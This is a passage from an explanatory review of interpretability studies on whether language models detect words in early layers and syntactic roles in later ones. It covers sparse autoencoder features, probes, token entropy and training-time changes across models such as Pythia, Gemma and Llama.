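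Zacharopoulos and colleagues did not alter the model's activations in the experiment, and they accept that only an intervention could settle whether the late layers recode the order. They also note that subject-first order is more common, so any shift might be towards common patterns in general. A further limitation they acknowledge is that they studied one construction in one language.

A more direct test would compare the two versions at the final word, "leaves", by which point the model has processed the same words in both. If the late layers convert verb-first order into subject-first, the verb-first vector should move towards the subject-first vector, which should stay roughly where it was. If both move towards each other, the model may just be discarding information that doesn't affect the next token, since both sentences need a full stop next.

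## Does the same order hold in other models, languages and constructions?

Hanna and Mueller tested Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b on English garden path sentences and found word detectors in lower layers than syntactic features. Other researchers have looked for an order across layers with other constructions, model families and languages. They generally agree that the first layers already distinguish kinds of words, but they place syntax at very different depths, partly because they count different things as syntax.

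### 145 properties in one model

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for SAE features that respond to 145 linguistic properties, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. The properties include plural nouns, relative clauses, politeness and metaphor.

For each property, they collected 50 sentences that have it and changed each one as little as possible to remove it. People wrote the first five pairs, language models expanded the set to 50, and people edited the result. One pair for "be" as a linking verb is "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse".

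A feature counts as "on" in a sentence when its activation reaches a threshold. Jing and colleagues calculate two probabilities over the pairs and combine them:

sufficiency = P(on in the original | off in the edited version)

necessity = P(off in the edited version | on in the original)

score = 2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity)

Suppose a feature is on in 20 of the 50 sentences with a relative clause and in none of the edited versions. It misses the other 30 relative clauses, so its sufficiency is only 20/50 = 0.4. Its necessity is 20/20 = 1, and its score is 0.57.

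GPT-4o then examined the ten highest-scoring features for each property and judged which ones matched it. Three linguists checked 290 of these judgements and agreed with 279.

To compare the layers, Jing and colleagues ran 50 varied English sentences through the model and ranked the labelled properties at each layer by how often and how strongly their features were active. They divided the model into four stages.

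| Layers | Main content | Some of the leading properties |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | morphology and core syntax | past tense, plural nouns, linking verbs, passive voice |
| 3–8 | complex constructions | relative clauses, omitted words, subject–auxiliary inversion |
| 8–15 | pragmatics, or how context and intention shape meaning | questions, discourse markers, politeness |
| 16–31 | semantics and rhetoric | metaphor, personification, imperatives |

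The boundaries are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper the last two stages cover layers 9–16 and 17–31.

Some of the "core syntax" may be word detection, since a model can often get past tense and plural number from the token alone. The grandmother pair also swaps "was" for "worked as", so a detector for forms of "be" would score as well as a feature for linking verbs in general. Word detectors are less likely to explain inversion at layers 3 to 8, because "Is the senator leaving?" and "The senator is leaving" differ only in word order and punctuation.

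In a separate check, a feature for intransitive verbs (verbs without an object) was active in 74 of 80 sentences with such verbs and in none of the 80 with transitive verbs. The feature could still be responding to particular verbs. A stricter test would use the same verb both ways, as in "the door opened" and "she opened the door".

The stages also show which properties rank highest at each depth, which is different from where the model represents them. Syntax doesn't disappear after layer 8. The average peak activation of the English syntactic features rose from 0.12 at layer 0 to 2.59 at layer 30. The other groups rose too, but at layer 30 the syntactic features were still more active than the semantic (2.01) and pragmatic (2.03) features.

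### Forcing linking verbs

Jing and colleagues tested a few properties by setting a feature to 10 or 0 while the model wrote text. GPT-4o judged whether the property had become more or less prominent. Random features from the same layer served as a control.

Forcing on features for linking verbs made these verbs more prominent in 52% of runs, compared with 24% for random features. Setting them to zero made linking verbs less prominent in 48% of runs, compared with 40%. To combine the results, Jing and colleagues first adjust each one for its control:

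enhancement = (52 − 24) / (100 − 24) = 0.37

removal = (48 − 40) / 48 = 0.17

They report the harmonic mean of the two as 22.9 out of 100. With 50 runs per feature, the removal result could easily be due to chance. They suggest that other features compensate when one is missing.

The enhancement result is stronger, although enhancement sometimes made the text worse. When asked about an ideal room, the model wrote "It should be airy and bright and airy." These features are at layer 18, well inside the stage for semantics and rhetoric, but linking verbs are among the leading properties of layers 0 to 2. So the model can use a syntactic feature well above the layers where its property is most prominent. Repeating the intervention for one property at every layer would show where it has the most influence.

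### Counting from the bottom

Complex constructions are prominent in the first quarter of Llama's layers, while the subject, object and clause-end features in Pythia-70m are about halfway up or higher. The table compares the three models by layer number and by relative depth.

| Model | Number of layers | Token features | Relative depth | Syntactic features | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
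| Pythia-70m | 6 | 0–1 | 0–17% | 3–4 | 50–67% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 26 | 0–2 | 0–8% | upper layers, no exact range | unknown |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0–2, with core syntax | 0–6% | 3–8 | 9–25% |

Absolute depth fits these figures better than relative depth. Syntactic features begin at layer 3 in both Pythia and Llama, which is 50% of the way through Pythia but only 9% of the way through Llama.

Models also seem to process word identity at similar absolute depths. Li and Subramani found that a word's base form was easiest to read at layers 0 to 2 in models with anywhere from 12 to 48 layers. Joining the pieces of a split word takes about as many layers in a 16-layer Pythia as in a 32-layer one. This makes sense if the early work takes only a few steps, which a deeper model doesn't need to spread over more layers.

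Relative depth may be better than layer number for comparing where later steps happen in different models. The attention heads that carry a subject's number to the verb are a little over 80% of the way up in Pythia models with 16 and 24 layers. A model can delay that step as long as the verb form is ready by the output. Early steps may therefore stay a fixed number of layers from the input, while later steps move up as models get deeper.

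The match at layer 3 could be a coincidence, because the studies differ in their methods and the constructions compared. Hanna and Mueller selected features by their effect on one prediction, whereas Jing and colleagues selected them by their response to a property and then ranked them by activity. The property list in *LinguaLens* includes direct objects, which would be the closest match to the object detectors in Pythia, but they aren't among the leading properties of any stage. The table therefore compares subjects and objects in one model with relative clauses and inversion in another.

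Training differs too. According to Li and Subramani's figures, Pythia-6.9b trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion.

A fairer test would repeat the garden path experiment in Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers. Subject and object features should appear around layers 3 and 4 if absolute depth matters, or around layers 12 to 16 if relative depth does.

### An order from lengths and angles

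All these results depend on a trained SAE or probe. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) looked for an order using only the lengths and directions of a model's own vectors. Penn, with Niu and colleagues, had earlier doubted that layer depth was the best way to explain BERT.

The method works on one paragraph and one layer at a time:

1. Choose a token and take its vector, u.
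2. Calculate the cosine similarity between u and the vector of every token in the paragraph.
3. Measure the length of each of those vectors.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts length from similarity. The share of the variation that the line explains, R², is the strength of the "magnet", and the slope gives its sign.

Suppose three vectors have similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to u, and lengths of 2, 3 and 4. These points fall exactly on a downward-sloping line, so u has a strength of −1. Liu and colleagues call such a token repelling, because vectors that point in the same direction as u are shorter. If those vectors are longer, the token is attracting. These names describe a correlation, and the calculation doesn't show that one vector changes the length of another.

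They applied this to 100 English paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B. Function words, such as determiners and conjunctions, tended to be repelling in the early layers, while content words, such as nouns and verbs, did not. The correlation between signed strength and word type reached 0.8 in these layers and weakened with depth. In the middle layers, the balance of repelling and attracting tokens changed differently in each model.

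The early pattern therefore appears in five quite different models, and no classifier could have learned it from labels. But "the" is a function word wherever it appears, so the result is about the kind of word, not its role in the sentence. It agrees with the first half of the order, in which early layers process words, but doesn't test the second half. Function words are also very frequent, so the vectors may reflect frequency. Comparing rare function words, such as "notwithstanding", with common nouns, such as "time", would help separate the effect of frequency from that of word type.

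Liu and colleagues also removed strong magnets from versions of BERT trained for two tasks, labelling each word's part of speech and deciding whether a text is positive or negative. They set the vectors of repelling tokens to zero in early layers and those of attracting tokens to zero in late layers. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random tokens. The table gives the accuracy that remained. Its layer numbers are 1 lower than the paper's, so that they start at 0.

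| Layer | Part of speech, magnets removed | Part of speech, random removed | Sentiment, magnets removed | Sentiment, random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 77.9% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 78.5% | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| 9 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 85.1% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 76.3% | 91.0% |
| 11 | 90.2% | 92.9% | 69.6% | 90.4% |

The layer-0 result is less selective than it looks. Sentiment has only two answers, so guessing would get about half right, and at 61.1% accuracy the model had lost most of its ability at that task too. Layer 1 is better evidence, because removing magnets there ruined part-of-speech labelling but affected sentiment hardly more than random removal did.

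In the late layers, sentiment clearly depends on the magnets. Removing them does not damage part-of-speech labelling, but this is weak evidence that late magnets are unimportant for syntax. Accuracy on that task is exactly the same in four cells, which suggests that its model had few or no strong attracting tokens to remove at layers 9 and 10.

### Giving a model the parse

The order of features in a trained model does not show where syntactic information would be most useful. Riaz, Kim and Surdeanu (2026), in *Beyond Sequence Order*, studied this by supplying syntactic information during training. Their main left-to-right model was Transformer-XL, an older design whose attention scores have one part for the content of two tokens and another for the distance between them.

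A separate parser gives each word tags that indicate roughly in which direction it attaches within the sentence's dependency tree. The tags leave out labels such as "subject" and "object". In the version that did best on syntax, they change only the distance part of the attention score:

new score = content + (1 + c) × position

Here c measures how well the query matches the tag on the other word. A good match strengthens any preference the head already has for that distance. If the head has no such preference, the tag has almost no effect.

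Riaz and colleagues trained models that received the tags from different layers onwards and tested them on SyntaxGym. This benchmark checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical continuation, such as "knows" rather than "know" after "The farmer near the clerks".

| Layers that receive the tags | SyntaxGym score |
|---|---|
| all layers | 80.6 |
| all except layer 0 | 73.5 |
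| none | 73.1 |

Skipping the first layer removed about 95% of the benefit, and starting even later lowered scores further. Early access to the tags matters a lot in this design, perhaps because every later layer can build on what the first one does with them.

This is compatible with subject detectors appearing at layer 3 of Pythia, because an ordinary model starts without a parse and needs some layers to work out the structure from the words. The experiment shows where a model benefits from being given the structure, but not where an ordinary model would work it out. Supplying the tags at layer 0 alone would show whether the later layers need them too.

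The tags can also contain information that a left-to-right model wouldn't have, because the parser reads the whole sentence. Its tag for "bill" in "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the archive" could reflect later words. Not every test score improved, and the score on BLiMP, which compares whole sentences, fell from 75.3 to 74.0.

### Reading in both directions

For BERT-like models, Riaz and colleagues got their most consistent gains by adding the tags to the word embeddings, before any attention. This raised BLiMP accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points in RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT. The best places to supply syntax therefore depend on the architecture, but they include the start in both kinds of model.

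BERT-like models have access to the words on both sides of a noun, which could make role features appear in earlier layers or only make them more accurate. In the most direct comparison, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped subjects and objects and found that both BERT and GPT-2 reflected the word in earlier layers and its role in later ones.

Li and Subramani found much the same pattern for word-level properties in both kinds of model, but information about a word's base form faded at different rates. A linear probe's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-large, while Pythia-6.9B kept much more of the information in its upper layers.

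The magnet study also found the same early pattern in BERT and in left-to-right models. Liu and colleagues gave the left-to-right models each paragraph twice and measured only the second copy, where every token could draw on the complete first copy, including the words that follow it. This makes the comparison with BERT fairer, but the results don't describe a left-to-right model reading a sentence for the first time.

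### Shared features across languages

A model that handles several languages could use one feature for plural nouns in all of them, or a separate feature for each. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues examined this across 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, 2025). Llama's training text is mostly English, while Aya's developers designed it for all 23.

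They trained a separate probe for each combination of a language and a grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense. They then found the 32 SAE features with the most influence on each probe and compared the lists across languages. Up to half of the distinct features on two languages' lists appeared on both, which would be about 21 of the 32 on each list. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

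Removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while the models translated, which often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation. Some properties required changing more than one feature.

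This is good evidence that grammatical categories are not tied to English words. It provides no evidence about the order in which they appear across layers, because Brinkmann and colleagues studied only layer 16. They also summed the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence before training the probes. A probe could therefore detect that a sentence contains a plural noun without identifying which noun is plural, let alone whether it is the subject.

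Jing and colleagues got a somewhat different result for 24 properties that exist in both Chinese and English. The two languages shared more features for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax, and more in the first 16 layers than in the last 16. But only two of the 24 properties were morphological, and Chinese marks little grammar with word endings, so this comparison can't establish how widely models share features for number or tense.

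Li and Subramani compared layers across languages, but only for word-level properties. They included the Goldfish models, which have the same 12-layer design and amount of training text for each of six languages. In every language, the probes recovered word identity best near the bottom layers. Their accuracy then fell much less in Russian (to between 0.6 and 0.8) than in Turkish. Both languages have rich systems of word endings, so the amount of inflection alone doesn't explain the difference.

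### From "-ans" to prepositions during training

Features also change within a single layer while a model trains. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, ACL 2026) followed features in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each by comparing saved copies of each model from different points in training.

Separate SAEs would produce different lists of features for each copy, with no simple way to match them. Bayazit and colleagues therefore used a crosscoder, which learns one list for several copies:

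f = ReLU(Σ_c W_e^c x^c + b_e)

x̂^c = W_d^c f + b_d^c

Here c stands for a copy of the model, x^c for its activation and x̂^c for its reconstruction. All copies share one list of feature activations, f, but each has its own encoder weights W_e^c and decoder weights W_d^c.

They estimated each feature's indirect effect on subship–verb agreement in every copy, then calculated each copy's share by dividing the size of the effect there by the total over the three copies. A share of 1 means that the feature affects agreement in only that copy. These are some of the features in Pythia-1b after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

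| Feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for broader groups thus replaced features for particular words and endings. This shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off, much as the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b kept changing after that model had learned the task.

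This sequence resembles the one across layers, but it appears during training, at a single middle layer. A model could learn word detectors first and still place them in any layer. Most of the later features in the table also respond to classes of words rather than to roles such as subject and object. Bayazit and colleagues labelled only the most influential features, based on the texts that activate them most strongly, so a label like "prepositions" could be too broad or too narrow.

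In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some early features were active in only one language, such as a feature for main verbs in English. By the end, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their ten most important features for number agreement. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and much of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from features for punctuation. One possible reason for Hindi's separate features is that a Hindi verb can agree with its object instead of its subject.

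### Languages and models still to test

Most of the layer-by-layer evidence that separates grammatical roles from words comes from English. *LinguaLens* also identified Chinese features, but its four stages are based on English sentences. The Greek experiments on word order and the tests of "promise" and "told" in Chinese and German each probed only one construction. For Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Russian, the studies here cover inflection, or features at one middle layer, but not whether subject and object features appear in later layers than word detectors.

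The evidence is equally limited across model families. Evidence from Qwen, Gemma 3 and OLMo mostly concerns word classes, inflection or a single layer. Llama-3.1-8B is much larger than Pythia-70m, but it is still a small model with an ordinary stack of layers. It is still unknown whether labelled features follow the same order in models with parallel residual streams or in models that run the same layers repeatedly.

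Russian would be a useful test because only some of its nouns change form between subject and object. "Studentka", a female student, becomes "studentku" as an object, so the token or its last piece can indicate the role. "Stol", a table, has the same form in both roles. If the order depends on when information about the role becomes available, a model should separate subjects from objects in the first layers for "studentka", but for "stol" only after attention has brought in the context.

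## Could the way features are found create the pattern?

Hanna and Mueller labelled at most 220 of the more than 620,000 SAE features in Pythia-70m. They chose these features for their effect on one prediction, and only from those the SAEs had extracted. Either the selection or the extraction could have shaped the result. For example, if SAEs miss most grammatical features in the first layers, the features they do find there would be mostly word detectors, even if the model represented grammar in those layers.

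### Scoring every feature in a layer

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, scored the features in every layer of three models without choosing a task or running any text. They compared each feature's encoder weights with each token's embedding:

score(i, t) = w_i · e_t

Here w_i is the row of the encoder matrix for feature i, and e_t is the embedding of token t. A high score means this embedding would push the feature towards being active. Liu and Deng counted a feature as tied to a token if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. They set the cut-offs using one early layer, so the results can be used to compare layers but don't give an absolute number of token detectors.

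In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of such features was very high in the first layers and fell quickly, to below 1% by about layer 11 of 32. Choosing features for a task therefore can't explain why token detectors appear in the early layers of this model. In two Gemma-2 models, the share was high in the first and last layers and lowest in the middle ones. Gemma uses the same table to embed tokens and to score the next token, so it is hard to distinguish features that detect a token from features that promote it using this measure.

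The method may also miss token detectors in later layers. A model could represent "bill" along a different direction at layer 20 than in its embedding, and a detector for that direction would score low. The method has no score for grammatical roles, so its results bear only on the part of the pattern that concerns word detectors.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features in six models for ones that respond to a single complete word, judging each feature by the text on which it was active. At least 60% of a feature's 20 strongest activations had to be on that word, and the second-strongest activation had to be at least 30% below the strongest. In GPT-2 Small, 364 features met these criteria, and 91% of them were in layer 0. In Gemma-2-2b, the features that met them were spread over more layers.

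Only 364 of the almost 295,000 features in the SAEs for GPT-2 Small pass the test. The rule about the second-strongest activation may partly explain why so few do. A perfect detector for "the" would respond equally strongly to every "the", so it would fail because there would be no gap between its two strongest activations. Dropping the requirement for a complete word raises the count to 4,227.

The count also depends on the SAEs. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues found almost no single-token features by this definition. They attribute this to the conversion of those SAEs from one activation function to another. When they used the features' directions instead, they found 2,872. But that test covers only the top 1% of features in each layer, so it can't show which layers have the most.

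Selection can also hide features. Solinsky and Pakhomov used slopes to search for plural-noun features in Pythia's first MLP. They found three with some kinds of sentence but only one with another kind, even though changing the other two by a realistic amount had a strong effect there too. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, the same kind of search missed important features in the embeddings, apparently because slopes shrink on the way back to the first layers. Hanna and Mueller averaged several slopes for each feature, which should reduce such errors. But these errors could still hide syntactic features in the first layers, so finding none in an exhaustive search of those layers would be better evidence that they are absent.

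### How many tokens activate a feature?

Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over the vocabulary:

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that is active on only one token has p = 1 for that token and an entropy of 0 bits. If it is equally active on eight tokens, p is 1/8 for each, and H = −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits.

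Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and sampled 100 features at random from each SAE. They calculated entropy from the texts on which each feature was most active. Entropy increased with depth, so features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens. Because the sample was random and the calculation needs no labels, neither the choice of a task nor anyone's interpretation of the features can explain the increase.

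Higher entropy doesn't make a feature syntactic. A feature whose activation is spread evenly over eight nouns in subject position has an entropy of 3 bits, and so does one spread evenly over eight words about cooking. A subject detector may also have lower entropy than expected, because some subjects are so common. If half of its activation fell on "he" and the other half was spread evenly over seven nouns, its entropy would be 2.4 bits.

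Later layers still have many features that depend on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined top-ranked candidates for reasoning features. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them got more than half of their activation from 30 tokens. The average was highest at layer 27 of Gemma-3-12B, so depth alone does not make features independent of particular words. However, 30 tokens cover most uses of a small grammatical class such as determiners, so a feature for that class would count as token-dependent by this measure.

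Another concern is that SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points find partly different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared features that reappear across such SAEs with features that don't. Both groups had one cluster with low token entropy and another with high entropy. So the division between narrow and broad features doesn't seem to be an accident of one SAE, even though many individual features don't reappear in others.

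### What SAEs may leave out

An SAE learns to reconstruct the model's activations, and much of the residual stream at any position reflects the current word. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that the stream for a word in context is very similar to the stream for that word alone, in all the models and layers tested. At layer 8 of GPT-2, 76% of the SAE features needed only a single token to activate. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the stream by identifying the word, and representing signals that add little to the stream improves the reconstruction less.

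Ordinary SAEs also process each position separately. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours local features over ones that stay active throughout a passage. They reserved 20% of an SAE's features for longer-lasting information and trained these to have similar activations at neighbouring tokens. On exam questions, the reserved features' activations grouped tokens by topic, while the other features' activations grouped them more by part of speech.

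Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let the SAE learn how long each feature should last. Each feature j has a state h_j that carries over from one token to the next:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Here a_j(t) is the feature's activation at token t, and λ_j is a learned number between 0 and 1. The SAE reconstructs the model's vector from the states instead of the activations. Suppose a feature is active once, with a_j = 1. If λ_j is 0.1, the state starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.09 at the next token. If λ_j is 0.9, it starts at 0.1 and is still about 0.035 ten tokens later.

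Most features were fast, with a small λ_j. To find out what information the slow ones carry, Luo and colleagues joined school and university exam questions on different topics, such as European history, and trained a probe to identify the current topic. The probe did nearly as well with the slowest features as with features chosen using the topic labels.

Ordinary SAEs therefore seem to neglect lasting information, but these two studies mainly recovered topic and context. Subjects, objects and clause ends are local too, since each belongs to a particular word or position, so a preference for local features should not favour word detectors over these. This preference would also have to change with depth to produce the order from words to syntax, but both studies compared SAEs at only one layer per model.

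The preference could matter more for grammatical features that span several words, such as being inside a relative clause. Ordinary SAEs can find at least some such features. In Pythia-70m, for example, feature 4:attn:429 stays active throughout a relative clause after a plural main subject. Training persistent SAEs at every layer would show whether ordinary SAEs miss others, and at which layers.

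Slow features can also be easy to mistake for syntactic ones. Their states carry information about the topic, but they are active more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, which often mark clause boundaries. A label based only on where such a feature is active could be badly wrong.

### SAEs on random networks

If SAEs created the order from word detectors to syntactic features, the same order should appear in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia with random weights. Some of these versions also had random embeddings, which stayed fixed for each token. As a further control, they used the trained model but replaced the embedding with a new random vector every time a token appeared.

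They also labeled each feature automatically and scored the label. A language model wrote the label from texts that activate the feature. The same model then used the label to predict whether the marked words in a text activate the feature.

| Model | Label scores | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | high | rises with depth |
| Random weights | often close to the trained model's | stays low |
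| Trained, with a new vector for each occurrence | near chance | high at every depth |

Label scores were therefore a poor test of whether a feature reflects anything the model has learned, especially in the larger models. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations were also often similar for trained and untrained models. Solinsky and Pakhomov likewise found that their SAEs for Pythia-70m explained about as much of the variance before the model was trained as afterwards.

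Random networks get good scores because they process the same token consistently. If "small" always has the same embedding, random layers will turn it into similar vectors each time, and an SAE can assign a feature to it. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, a layer-12 feature activated only on "small" and a layer-28 feature only on "lat" in their top texts. A word detector is therefore not evidence of learning, even in a late layer.

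Token entropy distinguishes trained models from models with random weights. In the random models, features remain tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, so the shift towards broader features depends on training and doesn't come from the SAE alone.

Combining the two measures separates the trained model from the random networks even more clearly. In the random networks, label scores tended to fall as entropy rose, because a feature active on many tokens usually had no simple description. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and high label scores, which respond to many words in a way that a short label predicts. Subject detectors should be in this group, along with features for topics and meanings. Heap and colleagues didn't divide the group further, so their controls support a shift from single words to broader categories, but not specifically to syntax.

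### Labels that are too broad

Automatic labels tend to leave out syntax, but they can also make a word detector look grammatical. The label for the "small" feature in the random network began "Adjectives describing size". Another feature was labeled as nouns for responsibilities and jobs, though its top examples were all the word "tasks". Someone sorting features by label alone could count both as features for word classes, even though the network has learned no grammar.

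Top examples can't reveal a feature's sensitivity, because they show only text on which it was active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate a feature.
2. Have a language model write ten new texts like them.
3. Count how many of the new texts activate the feature. If seven do, its sensitivity is 0.7.

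They applied this to a layer-12 SAE for Gemma-2-2b with about a million features. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The quality of the new texts does not explain the low sensitivity. People who compared them with the originals, without knowing which was which, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from texts that activate it, compared with 83% of the new texts that did activate it.

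Only about 6% of the well-labelled features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower. But the test left out rare features and those that stopped responding when Tian and colleagues shortened the text to ten tokens on either side. A feature for the end of a long clause could easily be left out this way, because it may need the word that opened the clause. The test could therefore overestimate the sensitivity of syntactic features. Average sensitivity was also lower in SAEs with more features, so a larger SAE won't necessarily give a more complete subject detector.

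Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. Because an SAE can use only a few features at a time, a general feature may stay inactive when a more specific one covers the same case. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on text about algebra if algebra has its own feature. Similarly, a subject detector might not activate on "he" if another feature responds to "he" as a subject.

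### "Politician" as a subject

Some features may respond to a word only in a particular role, like the pairs of words and roles that Zhang and McCoy studied. In their formula, each word has a vector f, each role has a vector r, and the model represents a sentence as the sum of their products:

T = Σ_i f_i r_iᵀ

Each product f_i r_iᵀ is a table of numbers, with one row for each number in f_i and one column for each number in r_i. Suppose "politician" is (1, 0), "bill" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, the products for "The politician signed the bill" add up to a table T with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the nouns changes the rows to (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the model instead added the vectors for the words and roles, both sentences would have the same total. Multiplying T by the subject vector recovers the subject, which is "politician"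 in the first sentence and "bill" in the second.

Zhang and McCoy also trained ordinary SAEs without any labels, alongside those they built from this formula. They checked how well the features matched pairs such as "actor" as subject. Their score is the probability that a feature is more active when its pair is present than when it is absent, so chance is 50%. The scores were 94% to 98% in three language models and 73% to 93% in three models designed to produce sentence embeddings.

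Ordinary SAEs can therefore learn features for words in specific roles, at least in an easy case. Every sentence had the form "the actor will see the chef", and with only 77 nouns and five verbs, there were few enough word-role pairs for each to have its own feature.

Such features would complicate the counts by layer. A feature that responds to "politician" only when it is the subject has a token entropy of 0 bits, the same as a feature that responds to "politician" everywhere. If later layers contain many features of the first kind, those layers are more syntactic than their entropy suggests. The garden path circuits contain examples, with separate features for "the" before subjects and "the" before objects. To find more, researchers would have to test narrow features from every layer on the same word in different roles.

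Other features may be hard to label because they mainly affect attention. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to find features that should make a position attract attention in the next layer. Zeroing one of these features typically changed the attention to its position 9 to 37 times as much as zeroing a comparable feature. If a model marks subjects so that later heads attend to them, these features might include that mark, even if it doesn't favour any recognisable set of tokens. One could look for it directly by comparing the features' activations on "keys" as a subject and as an object.
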